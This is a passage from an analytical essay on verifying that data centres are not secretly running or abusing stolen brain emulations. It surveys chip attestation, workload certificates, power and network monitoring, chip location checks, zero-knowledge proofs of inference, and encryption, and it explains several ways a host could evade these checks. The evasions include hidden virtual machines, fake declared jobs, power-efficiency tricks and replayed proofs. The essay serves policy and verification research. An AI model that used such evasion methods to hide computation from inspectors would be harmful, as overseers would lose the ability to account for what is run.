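These speeds are optimistic for the thief. A B200 performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second in the unencrypted Llama test, and at that rate every mind in the table would run ten times slower. In the middle case, the thief would also be short of memory. One percent of the site is 100 chips, but the synapses would fill the memory of about 550 B200s, so the thief would have to use memory on more chips or keep most of the data in slower storage.

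Even so, it takes far less hidden computing to break a ban on harming a mind than to break a limit on training. A torturer breaks the ban in the first minute, while a developer has to accumulate hidden operations for months to exceed the training limit. In the middle case, a minute of a mind's experience takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the site performs about 3 × 10²⁶ in a year. To rule out a single minute of torture in a year, the inspector would have to account for all but one in five million of the site's operations.

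Existing laws and proposals don't try to account for all the computing a site does. Ansari's September survey compares three threshold schemes, from the European Union, the United States and Britain. All three count the computing used to train a model and ignore the computing used to run it. A stolen emulation needs no training, so a thief could run it for years without adding to the count.

### Six layers of verification

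The most detailed study of completeness is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. It examines how rival states could check each other's large AI projects and identifies six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

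Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way. Their conclusion covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

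The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but they work best when a violation needs many accomplices. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, whereas one engineer might be enough to run a stolen brain file, and someone torturing a digital mind might work alone.

The technical layers contain several separate remedies. The readiness column below mostly follows Baker and colleagues and Ansari's April survey.

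| Remedy | What it measures | What it limits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-machine attestation | All the software loaded since power-on | What a reporting machine can start | Parts are common, but current AI chips are probably not secure enough |
| Workload certificates | The code and data of each job | Unreported jobs on a reporting chip | A simple version exists; the version that owners can't withhold is an outline |
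| Re-running samples | Whether declared results are reproducible | False claims about declared work | Limited experiments |
| Memory challenges | How fast a chip answers | Spare fast memory at that moment | Experimental |
| Power readings | Electricity use | Total computing, roughly | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Network readings | Data passing a tapped link | Hidden work that has to use the link | Research designs |
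| Chips that need permission | Whether a chip has a current licence | All use of chips with the lock | Years of research and development |

### Attesting to the whole machine

Whole-machine attestation addresses the problem of hidden virtual machines by starting the chain of hashes at power-on, so it covers the hypervisor too. An inspectorate could approve a hypervisor that starts only virtual machines from an allow-list and records each one. A server that loaded a different hypervisor would report a measurement that didn't match the approved one.

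Such a hypervisor would at least be small enough to check. Baker and colleagues note that some open-source hypervisors have tens of thousands of lines of code exposed to attack, compared with millions in Linux. One security expert they interviewed was confident that, after extensive auditing, such a hypervisor could suit even high-stakes uses.

The host could still load the approved hypervisor, send a report, and restart the server with different software. A hardware counter that never decreases could catch this by counting every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. An inspector could also demand fresh reports at random times, with deadlines too short for the host to switch the software back, or check electricity meters for signs of a restart.

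All of this depends on hardware the suspect owns. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technologies from Intel and AMD. If a flaw could be fixed only with new chips, replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Certificates that an owner cannot withhold

With workload certificates, each chip's system software signs a record of what the chip ran. The owner tells the software whether a job is training a model or running one, and which parts of memory will hold the model and the data. The software checks these claims against the code and the movement of data before signing.

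A dishonest owner would delete the certificate for the stolen mind. To expose this, the chip could keep a count, in storage that nobody can reset, of the certificates it issues. If the count is 4,310 and the owner hands over 4,309 certificates, the inspector knows one job is missing. The certificates could also record the chip-hours each job used, so a missing job would leave a gap in the total.

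The counter would be a strong remedy if it worked, because it could expose a job of any size. But the software still has to recognise what it is certifying, and Baker and colleagues say that identifying a model's numbers when the owner has disguised them is an unsolved problem. A thief might declare the stolen emulation as a weather simulation and receive a certificate for that, so a complete count could still include a false description.

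### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can test the accuracy of a declaration by repeating part of the work on a computer that she trusts. Suppose a host hides its real activity by declaring jobs that never ran. If a fraction f of the declared jobs are fake and the inspector repeats n of them at random, her chance of finding at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of jobs are fake and an inspector repeats 300 chosen at random, she has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake. If only one job in five million is fake, she would need to repeat about 15 million jobs for the same chance.

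Repeating a job shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but the host might have obtained the result with less computing than it declared. It could run a job once and declare it twice, or submit a program full of useless steps that it skipped in the real run. Either trick frees computing time that is logged as used. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and using software to find useless steps, and they think the useless steps are harder to find.

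Using this method on a lawful emulation would create an unlicensed duplicate, which is what the inspector is looking for. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a physics simulation by repeating the interval between two saved states. For the clinic's patient, this would mean starting a second copy of the patient from the 10:00 file and making that copy live until 10:05. The two runs might also end differently even if the clinic had done nothing wrong, because chips can round numbers slightly differently and a brain might amplify the difference.

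### Challenging the memory

A memory challenge tests whether certain data are in a GPU's fast memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a version in which the GPU keeps a large block of known data.

The inspector sends a nonce at a random moment. To compute its answer, the GPU must scramble the block with it and read the result in an unpredictable order. If the host has moved the block to slower storage to make room for something else, the answer arrives late. The delay is statistical evidence, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), so one late answer proves little.

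This check suits emulations particularly well because a person's synapses take up so much memory. If the 10,000 GPUs were B200s, they would have about 1.8 petabytes of fast memory, and 100 terabytes of synapses would occupy 5.5 percent of it. But if challenges showed that declared data filled 95 percent of every chip's memory, the unexplained 5 percent would still total about 92 terabytes. A low-detail emulation without individual synapses could fit in far less.

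Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which the inspector sends a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory and asks for the data back. A thief could save the hidden mind to disk and restore it after the test. The clinic would have to move its lawful patient out of memory too, so the inspector couldn't run this test often.

### Power meters and network taps

An electricity meter outside the chips doesn't rely on data from them, but it measures power rather than the amount of computing, which the inspector needs to know. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips perform from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of the operations they are capable of, depending on the work and the programming.

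One method compares the hours that chips are active with the hours that the declared work should take. Suppose the inspector assumes that the host's programs reach 50 percent of the chips' capacity, but its engineers have reached 55 percent without telling her. The declared work then takes only 91 percent of the time she allows, and the host can use the other 9 percent of that time for anything it likes. If she assumes a higher figure to be safe, honest hosts with less efficient programs will fail the check. She would have even less evidence for choosing a figure for emulations, since nobody has ever run one.

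*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* examines how far a perfect meter could limit hidden work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) describes a host that controls the chips' clock speed, their idle states and the format of the numbers they use, all of which can change the energy needed for each operation. The host could therefore do the declared work with less energy than the inspector expects and use the saved power for something else. The inspector also can't tell from the meter whether the declared work ran at all.

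An inspector could look at the pattern of the current as well as the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a classifier that distinguished AI training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for families of models it had not been trained on. The paper itself studies a stricter check, in which the inspector records the patterns of permitted work and then looks for departures from them. Its 23.4 hours of recordings include a form of cheating in which training runs beside the declared work and uses only idle capacity. A thief could try to run a slow emulation in the same way.

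Network taps record data instead of electrical current. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the host can later show which declared job each piece of traffic belongs to. This could expose a company that runs an engineer's stolen brain file and sells its labour over the internet. It would help much less against a torturer who carries a brain file in on a disk and watches from inside the building.

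Taps between the chips would capture more, because an emulation spread over hundreds of GPUs has to exchange signals constantly. But Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to store only samples or analyse the data as it passed. Tapping the fastest links would also require changes to proprietary hardware. Confidential computing also encrypts the traffic, so the clinic would have to share its keys with the inspector's equipment or give up some of the encryption that protects its patient.

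### Chips that need permission

A chip could be designed to stop working, or slow down, unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Baker and colleagues call such chips compliance-locked. The inspector would renew a licence only after receiving the chip's workload certificates, so a chip in a secret building would soon become useless. This is the only technical remedy in the table that works on undeclared machines.

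Ansari describes a design that puts thousands of small security blocks on a chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the metering would take another four years to spread widely. Chips sold before it is developed would not have it.

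A lock also gives whoever grants the licences the power to stop a lawful patient's life by refusing one. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Another of their options is to let the host's own designated chips grant the licences while the inspector watches their communications, so that she would know about every licence but could not block any.

### Machines that never report

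A register of chips could help an inspector find servers that send no reports. If the register lists 500 GPUs bought by a firm but only 480 send reports, the inspector can ask to see the other 20.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, checking who owns them and where they are. They suggest that users with only a few chips could be exempt. That exemption makes sense for frontier AI, but on the low estimate of the computing a digital mind needs, a single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could run a person at full speed. The exemption would then cover someone running a prohibited mind on one chip.

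The United States has come closest to checking where chips are, to stop smuggling to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, regular certification by American companies, and an exchange of messages with a trusted server at a known location. The last method relies on the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the server gets a chip's reply within four milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without a copy of its key nearer the server. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s.

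The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators were expected to add it to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would not create compliance-locked chips. CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that bars reading the text as requiring a kill switch.

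A location check of this kind would show an inspector roughly where a chip was, but not which building it was in or what it was running. Also, the bill is about exports, so it would do little to find a thief who bought chips domestically.

Many chips are already missing from any such record. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips could do the arithmetic for 140 middle-case emulations running at full speed. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

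Informers may find some of this hardware before new technology does. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a programme to encourage whistleblowers to report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Smuggling thousands of chips involves buyers, shippers and warehouse staff, any of whom might report it. But a thief who needs only a few chips can buy them openly without telling anyone what they are for.

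## Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector verify that a statement about a computation is true without learning anything else. The proof relies on mathematics, so it doesn't matter who made the chip or who has opened the server. It also has no attestation key, which a suspect could steal and use to sign false reports about any software.

For example, the clinic could try to prove that an output came from the approved emulator running a brain file on the consent register, without revealing the file.

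### Equations, a commitment and a random check

For example, a toy program takes two hidden numbers, a and b, adds them to get s, and multiplies s by a to get the output, y. The clinic's numbers are 3 and 4, so s is 7 and y is 21.

1. The clinic writes each step as an equation that holds if the step is correct: s − a − b = 0 and y − s × a = 0.
2. It commits to a, b and s by publishing a hash of them mixed with a random number. The inspector can't guess the values from the hash, and the clinic can't change them later. The register already holds commitments to 3 and 4, so the clinic can't switch to other inputs.
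3. The inspector picks a random weight for each equation, for example 5 and 8.
4. The clinic proves that 5 × (s − a − b) + 8 × (y − s × a) = 0 without revealing a, b or s.

Suppose a dishonest clinic claims that the output is 23 and commits to s = 8. The left-hand sides of the equations now come to 1 and −1. These errors would cancel if the inspector added them unweighted, but with her weights they give 5 − 8 = −3. To cheat, the clinic would have to guess the weights before committing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that draws its random numbers for this kind of check from about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

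A real program has billions of equations, too many for the inspector to add up herself. A method called sumcheck shortens the work. In each round the clinic sends a short summary, the inspector replies with a random number, and the sum left to check is half as long. A trillion equations take about 40 rounds. To finish the check, she then needs only a few values calculated from the committed data.

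To check those values, she looks at a small random sample of the data. She could miss a single false number from a clinic, so the system first expands the data with an error-correcting code. Changing one number then changes more than half of the expanded data.

The inspector doesn't have to be present. The clinic can calculate the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, and it can't control the hashes well enough to cheat. Anyone can check the finished proof years later.

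The sampled data in each proof would reveal a little about the patient, so a zero-knowledge system masks them with random numbers. Solberg's system does not do this yet, and Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct all of a model's weights. If the same were true of an unchanging brain file, a clinic that published one proof a minute would reveal the patient's whole file in about two weeks.

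### What a proof costs

The best measurements of the overhead of these proofs come from tests on language models. Solberg collected the figures in the table. The GPT-2 test comes from *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues. zkLLM is an academic system from 2024, and FlashProve is a 2026 system from the AI company Anthropic.

| System | Model and amount of text | Hardware | Proving time | Zero-knowledge |
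|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, 0.12 billion parameters, length not stated | 16-core processor | 22 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 223 s | Yes |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |
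| Solberg | The same model, 16,384 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | No |

The systems differ in what they prove. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve normally checks just one output token per prompt, while Solberg's proofs cover every token of the reply.

The overhead of proving that a model was run correctly has fallen greatly. A researcher's note on a May 2026 talk, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), put it at more than 1,000 times. In June, Gloria Z wrote that proofs slow AI models by several orders of magnitude. By November, Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the work they covered, or about 90 times as long as the same work in faster standard software. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at roughly 71 to 93 times.

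Attestation still has far less overhead. Jin and colleagues needed 98 milliseconds to create a report and 5 milliseconds to check it, whereas Solberg's proof takes 92 seconds to create and 19 seconds to check, and fills 135 megabytes. The comparison is imperfect because the language model in Jin and colleagues' test ran outside the protected area. But Asad and Grunseid ran whole models on protected GPUs, which reduced output by at most 39 percent. A clinic that chose proofs over attestation would take on at least a hundred times as much overhead to avoid trusting AMD, Intel or Nvidia.

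A cryptographic proof might also require changing the digital person, because it needs exact arithmetic, and ordinary AI software rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and on what else is running. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. For Qwen2.5, this version's most likely next token differs from the original's 13.7 percent of the time. Its scores on two standard tests fall by only 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points, so most of these differences do little harm. How similar rounding would affect a digital person is unknown.

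Song, an independent researcher, avoids the whole-number version by checking random samples of the original computation and allowing for rounding errors. The system's default settings let a company skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof, but its security rests partly on experiments with AI models instead of cryptography.

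### Proving the work of a brain emulation

Solberg's Qwen2.5 test covered about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations in 92.5 seconds, or roughly 3 × 10¹² per second. At that rate, one GPU would take about four days to prove the 10¹⁸ operations in one experienced second of the middle-case emulation. If 100,000 GPUs shared the work perfectly, it would take 3.5 seconds. Running the same second under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would take 20 minutes on a similar number of chips, even with the synapses left unencrypted.

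The actual amount of computation would probably be higher. Language models mostly multiply large blocks of numbers, and sumcheck can prove a whole block at once with much less computation than proving each multiplication separately. Some of that reduction would be lost with a brain because its wiring is irregular.

The proof would also have to cover changes in the patient's synapses as the patient learns. The closest measurements are for AI training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports 122 to 249 seconds to prove fine-tuning work, in which a trained model learns from new data, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters with one A100. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, plus at least 124 seconds per billion parameters to commit to the weights. Committing to 100 trillion synapses at that rate would take nearly five months on the same hardware. At FlashProve's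 faster rate, it would take about a week on one H100, but the clinic would need a way to update the commitment as the patient changed.

### Proving an encrypted computation

Under ordinary FHE, a host can silently alter a ciphertext and injure the person it encodes. Verifiable FHE prevents this by requiring the host to prove that

result = Eval(agreed circuit, ciphertext₁, …, ciphertextₖ)

Suppose a tenant sends the ciphertexts 5,012 and 7,012 and asks for their product. The host returns 35,144,144 with a proof that it multiplied them. If the host had replaced one ciphertext with the plain number 1, it could not have produced a valid proof.

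An inspector would need a proof that anyone can check, which not every version of verifiable homomorphic encryption provides. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) defines the checking step as one that uses the secret key, so only the tenant can perform it.

Proving adds computation on top of what encryption already requires. If proving also multiplied the computing time of encrypted work by 50, the middle-case emulation would need about 17 hours for each experienced second instead of 20 minutes. Applying that factor here is a guess, since Solberg measured it on unencrypted work. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) aims to make proofs of encrypted work more efficient for CKKS, the approximate-arithmetic scheme.

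Even a perfect proof of this kind doesn't show the inspector what the ciphertexts contain, because the host performs the same operations whatever the contents. It also doesn't show where they came from. *Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) notes this gap and proposes putting hidden marks in ciphertexts to show their origin. A clinic might use such marks to recognise a stolen encrypted file, but a thief who also had the key could decrypt the file and encrypt it again without the marks.

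To learn about the contents, the inspector needs a further proof from whoever holds the secret key. The tenant would have to prove three things together:

1. The tenant knows the secret key that matches this public key.
2. That key decrypts these ciphertexts to a certain set of data.
3. An agreed test for prohibited minds, applied to the data, gives the answer "no".

The inspector would learn only that all three statements are true. A guilty tenant could no longer decrypt a "yes" and report a "no". An innocent clinic would also be safer, because it could read the test before answering and would never have to decrypt a ciphertext that a stranger had chosen.

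The proof confirms only the test's result, and the test can miss a stolen brain. A thief who disguised the brain, or encrypted it a second time inside the first layer, could still truthfully prove that the test returned "no". If the tenant has destroyed the key, nobody can produce the proof.

### A key that reveals one fact

Functional encryption would let the inspector get an answer without asking the tenant each time. An authority keeps a master key and uses it to make other keys, each tied to one function. Someone who holds the key for a function f can learn f(x) from an encryption of x, but nothing more about x.

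A simplified scheme for weighted sums shows how a key can do this. Suppose the hidden numbers are 4 and 7. The tenant encrypts them by adding the secret numbers 31 and 58, which gives 35 and 65. The authority wants the inspector to learn only 2 × 4 + 3 × 7, so it gives her the key 2 × 31 + 3 × 58 = 236. She calculates

2 × 35 + 3 × 65 − 236 = 29

This is the right answer, and many other pairs of numbers would give the same one. But if the authority also gives her the key for the plain sum, 31 + 58 = 89, she learns that the two numbers add up to 11 and can work out that they are 4 and 7. Each additional key reveals another fact about the data, and enough keys reveal all of it. Real schemes use public-key encryption so that the tenant can encrypt new data without knowing the authority's secret numbers.

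In principle, one of these keys could compute the test for prohibited minds and reveal only a single bit, whether such a mind is present. Cryptographers have designed schemes that could handle any such function, but the general ones rely on program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but the secrets inside it stay hidden. Obfuscation is too slow to use on programs of any real size. If the authority issues only one key, a general scheme can instead use learning with errors, the problem behind most FHE. One key might be enough for an inspector, but this approach also needs far too much computation for a test that reads a whole brain.

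The practical schemes compute weighted sums or, with more work, sums of products of pairs of hidden numbers. That is enough to recognise encrypted handwritten digits, and it might be enough for a crude search for one person. The authority could use the synapse strengths from a scan of that person's brain as the weights, and a stolen copy of the brain would then give an unusually high sum. The thief could defeat the search by listing the neurons in a different order.

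It is difficult to decide who should hold the master key. A tenant could refuse to issue the inspector's key, while an inspectorate could issue itself a key for the function that returns all the data and read every patient's mind. If several independent bodies each held part of the master key, they would have to agree on every function, but the patients would have to trust them not to collude.

The tenant must also encrypt the right data with the authority's public key. A functional key can't read ordinary FHE ciphertexts, so the clinic would have to encrypt a separate copy of the patient's state and prove that it matched the copy on the server. A thief would encrypt a harmless file instead and not disclose the stolen one.

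### Computing that no proof covers

None of these methods can show that the host ran no other computations. Solberg's system proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, verifiable FHE proves that a circuit produced certain ciphertexts, and functional encryption reveals a fact about the ciphertexts that the inspector receives. A stolen copy running on another server would not change any of these results, so ruling out other computations requires separate evidence about the hardware.

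The proof is not tied to a particular machine. Song says a proof in his system is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". A trace is the record of a computation's intermediate values. The host could have produced it earlier or in another country.

The proof also doesn't show how many times the computation ran. When Solberg's system always picks the most likely token, the same prompt gives the same proof, so a server can save the proof and send it again. A firm that ran forty copies of an emulation on the same inputs could likewise generate one proof and present it as evidence of a single licensed run.

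Proving could even make hidden work harder to find, because it gives the host a reason to own far more chips. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the emulation, the clinic needs 51 units of computing for every unit the patient uses. If its engineers secretly cut the computing needed for proofs by 2 percent, the clinic has one unit to spare, enough to run a second person at full speed while still delivering every proof on time.

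## What a law could require, and whom encryption protects

A digital person would have stronger reasons than a bank or a hospital to want a computer that its owner can't inspect. A patient emulated on a rented server depends on the host for every thought. If the host can read the server's memory, it can copy her, sell the copy, or edit her memories and opinions.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future economy in which emulations do most of the work. Hanson expects most of them to fear "mind-theft", because a thief could torture or enslave a stolen copy and learn its secrets. He also argues that slave owners would make little profit, because cheap copying would push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. But enslaving the first people scanned could still be profitable, because their labour would be scarce, and low profits would not deter a torturer,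 who isn't looking for profit.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, consider emulation comparatively safe if computer security lets owners keep control of their computing power, and more dangerous if thieves can easily take it.

### How attestation could serve the person inside

An encrypted brain file is useless without its key, so a digital person can insist that a host pass remote attestation before it gets the key. One arrangement would work like this:

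1. The laboratory encrypts the file as it scans the brain, and gives the key to a trustee that the patient has chosen.
2. The patient and the trustee agree on the conditions: which emulator may run her, on whose machines, with what firmware and in how many copies.
3. A host that wants to run her sends the trustee an attestation report, and its virtual machine receives the key only if the report meets the conditions.
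4. The emulator starts her in protected memory, and writes her state to disk only in encrypted form.

Her safety then depends on what the agreed emulator allows. *Secure homes for digital people*, a proposal posted on a forum, describes a virtual home that its occupant controls. She decides whether and how to hear a visitor, can leave any outside virtual world quickly, and can pause herself for as long as she likes. Nobody else can directly alter her mind or her simulated body. The design uses program obfuscation instead of trusted hardware, and the obfuscation would slow her down by an estimated factor of about ten billion. One second of her life would take more than 300 years to compute, though further research might greatly reduce that. A TEE could enforce the same rules at close to full speed if the hardware is reliable.

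The trustee has to check the machine before the patient wakes up, because a host that is already running her without protection can show her a forged report or edit her memory of having read a bad one. If a thief gets an unencrypted copy of the scan, the conditions on the key no longer protect her from him.

Attestation also can't make a host keep her running. A host that gains nothing from her can delete her, or isolate her in her home by cutting off all her messages. An outside body could check regularly that each emulation was still running and in contact with other people, but it would need some way to punish a host that failed the check.

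### Rewinding and duplicating a saved mind

Memory encryption doesn't stop a host from reusing an old saved state. Suppose the emulator saves the patient to the host's disk every night. The host keeps Monday's file, and on Wednesday it restarts her from it instead of Tuesday's. The software still has the right measurement, and the key still decrypts the file. AMD's protection against old data covers the memory of a running virtual machine, but not files on a disk.

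Rewinding gives the host enormous power to manipulate her. Suppose she would reveal a password in only one conversation out of a thousand. If the host restarts her from the same moment 5,000 times and tries a different approach each time, the chance that she gives in at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3 percent

She would remember only the successful conversation, and would think that she had spoken to an honest stranger once.

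The host can also start two machines from one file. A counter outside the host's control can prevent both abuses. Each saved file carries a number, and the emulator starts only if that number matches the counter. If the counter stands at 42, the host can't use file 41. If the host tries to start two machines from file 42, the first moves the counter to 43, so the second won't start. The trustee could keep the counter, or a small tamper-resistant chip could hold it.

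In a stricter design, the chip signs and numbers every message that reaches her, so the host can't restart her and try a different message. The host could still replay the old messages in the same order. It would learn nothing new, but if the day had included torture, she would go through it again. A TEE can prevent this too, because it has a source of fresh random numbers, which software alone lacks, and can require a new signature that covers them.

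The chip could be a very simple device that holds two secrets, one for 0 and one for 1. It reveals whichever one the host asks for and destroys the other. To send the patient a message, the host calculates the message's 256-bit hash and uses up one device for each bit. The host can't later send a different message at the same point, because that would require secrets the devices have destroyed. One message a second would use up about 22 million devices a day, so a chip that can sign messages is more practical. A quantum version, so far only a sketch, might avoid using up devices because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

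Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) suggests using physically unclonable functions to prevent copying as well as access. Its anonymous writer disclaims any expertise. The method could tie a file to one chip, but the host could still rewind the patient on that chip.

The counter rule that stops a thief from restoring file 41 would also stop an honest clinic from restoring it after a disk failure destroys file 42. The patient might not lose much by going back to file 41, since Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of experience. But the trustee would have to be able to make exceptions to the rule, and a dishonest trustee could use that power to rewind her as easily as an unprotected host could.

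### Hosts that identify themselves

Another forum proposal lets an emulation learn something about who is running her and how often. It uses a blockchain, a public record that anyone can add to but takes a great deal of computing to forge. The emulator posts her name and a hash of her state, waits until strangers have added many more blocks, and then lets her continue. If it finds too many posts in her name, it stops. Hosts sign their posts, so those that treat emulations well can build a reputation and attract more emulations.

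A malicious host could show her an old copy of the chain, but it would have to calculate every new block itself to keep deceiving her. She could also compare the rate of new blocks with her own sense of time to estimate how fast she was running.

The method can't count exact copies. Forty copies that receive identical messages post the same hash, so the record looks the same as it would for one. Reputation is also a weak defence against a torturer, who can open a new business under a new name. If emulations refused every host without a track record, honest new hosts could never build one.

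All these safeguards assume that the person inside, or someone loyal to her, set the conditions. Rogaway (2015), a cryptographer, writes that "cryptography rearranges power". A TEE takes power from the host and gives it to whoever controls the key. If an employer controls the key to an engineer's emulation, the hardware that would have protected her from thieves confines her instead. The attestation report could be identical whether the hardware protects her or confines her, so a law that protected encryption for everyone would also protect the employer.

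### Four possible rules

A legislature could respond in several ways. The table compares four rules, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Rule | What it can detect | Cost to honest users | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for hosts who know | Offences that somebody reports | Low, apart from false reports | Nobody, until a report arrives |
| Attestation for large servers | Unapproved software on machines that report | Reviews, delays and approved hardware | Tenants, whose choice of software the inspector learns |
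| A key share held by a court | Anything the deposited key can decrypt | The risk that the shares leak | Every lawful emulation |
| A ban on large unreadable workloads | Big encrypted computations, whatever they contain | No large-scale private computing | Emulations too big to stay under the limit |

**A law could hold hosts liable only if they know they are running a prohibited mind.** The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 treats illegal content this way. Under Article 6, a hosting company isn't liable for what a customer stores if it doesn't know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor customers or search for signs of illegal activity. Lawmakers had posts and files in mind, so applying the Act to a running mind is an analogy.

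Encryption makes this exemption very broad. A host that rents out confidential virtual machines can truthfully say that it never knows what they contain, so enforcement would depend on informers, or on a customer who recognised the victim from the victim's answers. The exemption doesn't apply when the customer acts under the host's authority or control, so it should not protect a company that runs a stolen mind on its own servers. A thief could still set up two companies and hide the connection between them.

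A host that receives a report can't look inside the virtual machine to check whether the accusation is true. If it deletes the machine, a malicious accuser can get a lawful patient killed. The law could instead require hosts to pause the machine and keep its encrypted state until a court has heard from both sides.

**Attestation for large servers.** A data centre above a certain size would need a licence, and to keep it, its machines would have to report that they were running approved software. This would catch a thief who ran a stolen brain file on an unapproved emulator, but not one who loaded the file into an approved emulator. It would also miss any server that didn't report. A threshold of a hundred GPUs would exclude a low-detail emulation running on a single chip.

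The rule would suit open-source emulators, because anyone could read the code behind an approved measurement. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open development for a different reason. They think it would make emulation safer if the computers are secure, though perhaps more dangerous if they aren't.

An inspectorate might want to add a program that examines the data inside each protected area. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material raises a similar issue for private messages. As Aranha and Melissaris (2025) describe it, services would search for prohibited content on the user's own device, where encryption doesn't hide it. They argue that these searches turn encryption from a right to secrecy into a "conditional privilege of use", and that researchers have paid too little attention to whether the searches are feasible or compatible with people's rights.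 An emulated patient who lost this privilege could lose the only machine she is allowed to run on.

A law could require the tenant to deposit two shares of its key with separate bodies, a court and an independent trustee, while keeping the whole key for everyday use. In a simplified version with keys from 0 to 99, the key 58 could be split into 23 for the court and 35 for the trustee. Either number alone is consistent with every possible key. With a warrant, the two bodies could add their shares to recover the key and read the data.

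This is the only one of the four rules that could reveal torture by a tenant with a lawful file and approved software. But it would work only if a guilty tenant deposited the right key. The tenant could prove cryptographically that the key shares matched the outer layer of encryption and still hide the victim under a second layer inside it.

The danger to honest people is also greater than with messages or bank records, because someone who steals a decrypted brain file can run the person, not just learn a secret. Hanson suggests that archived copies could help establish what someone knew and intended. But a court that could start a copy of a suspect could also rewind it between questions, and even an honest court might be tempted to do so.

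Hanson describes limiting what investigators reveal by having a short-lived copy of an emulated police officer study the private information, report only violations of the law, and then stop running. For private disputes, he imagines a sealed "safe" where copies of two people discuss a secret and send out a single bit. Both methods restrict what information gets out, as long as the hardware is sound. The person whose information is inspected still has to trust that the officer's copy won't miss a disguised victim or flag a harmless oddity, and nobody can question the copy afterwards. Cryptographic methods can disclose a single fact without an officer, but they need an exact test.

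A law could ban large workloads that inspectors can't read. An inspector would measure a site's electricity use and ask the tenant to decrypt any workload above the limit. The offence would be refusing to decrypt, so the inspector wouldn't have to recognise a mind.

A one-megawatt power limit would severely restrict FHE. On the middle estimate, one second of experience takes about 2 gigawatt-hours when the synapse strengths are encrypted. One megawatt supplies 8.8 gigawatt-hours in a year, enough for about four seconds of a victim's experience. If FHE became a hundred times faster, the same limit would allow about seven minutes a year.

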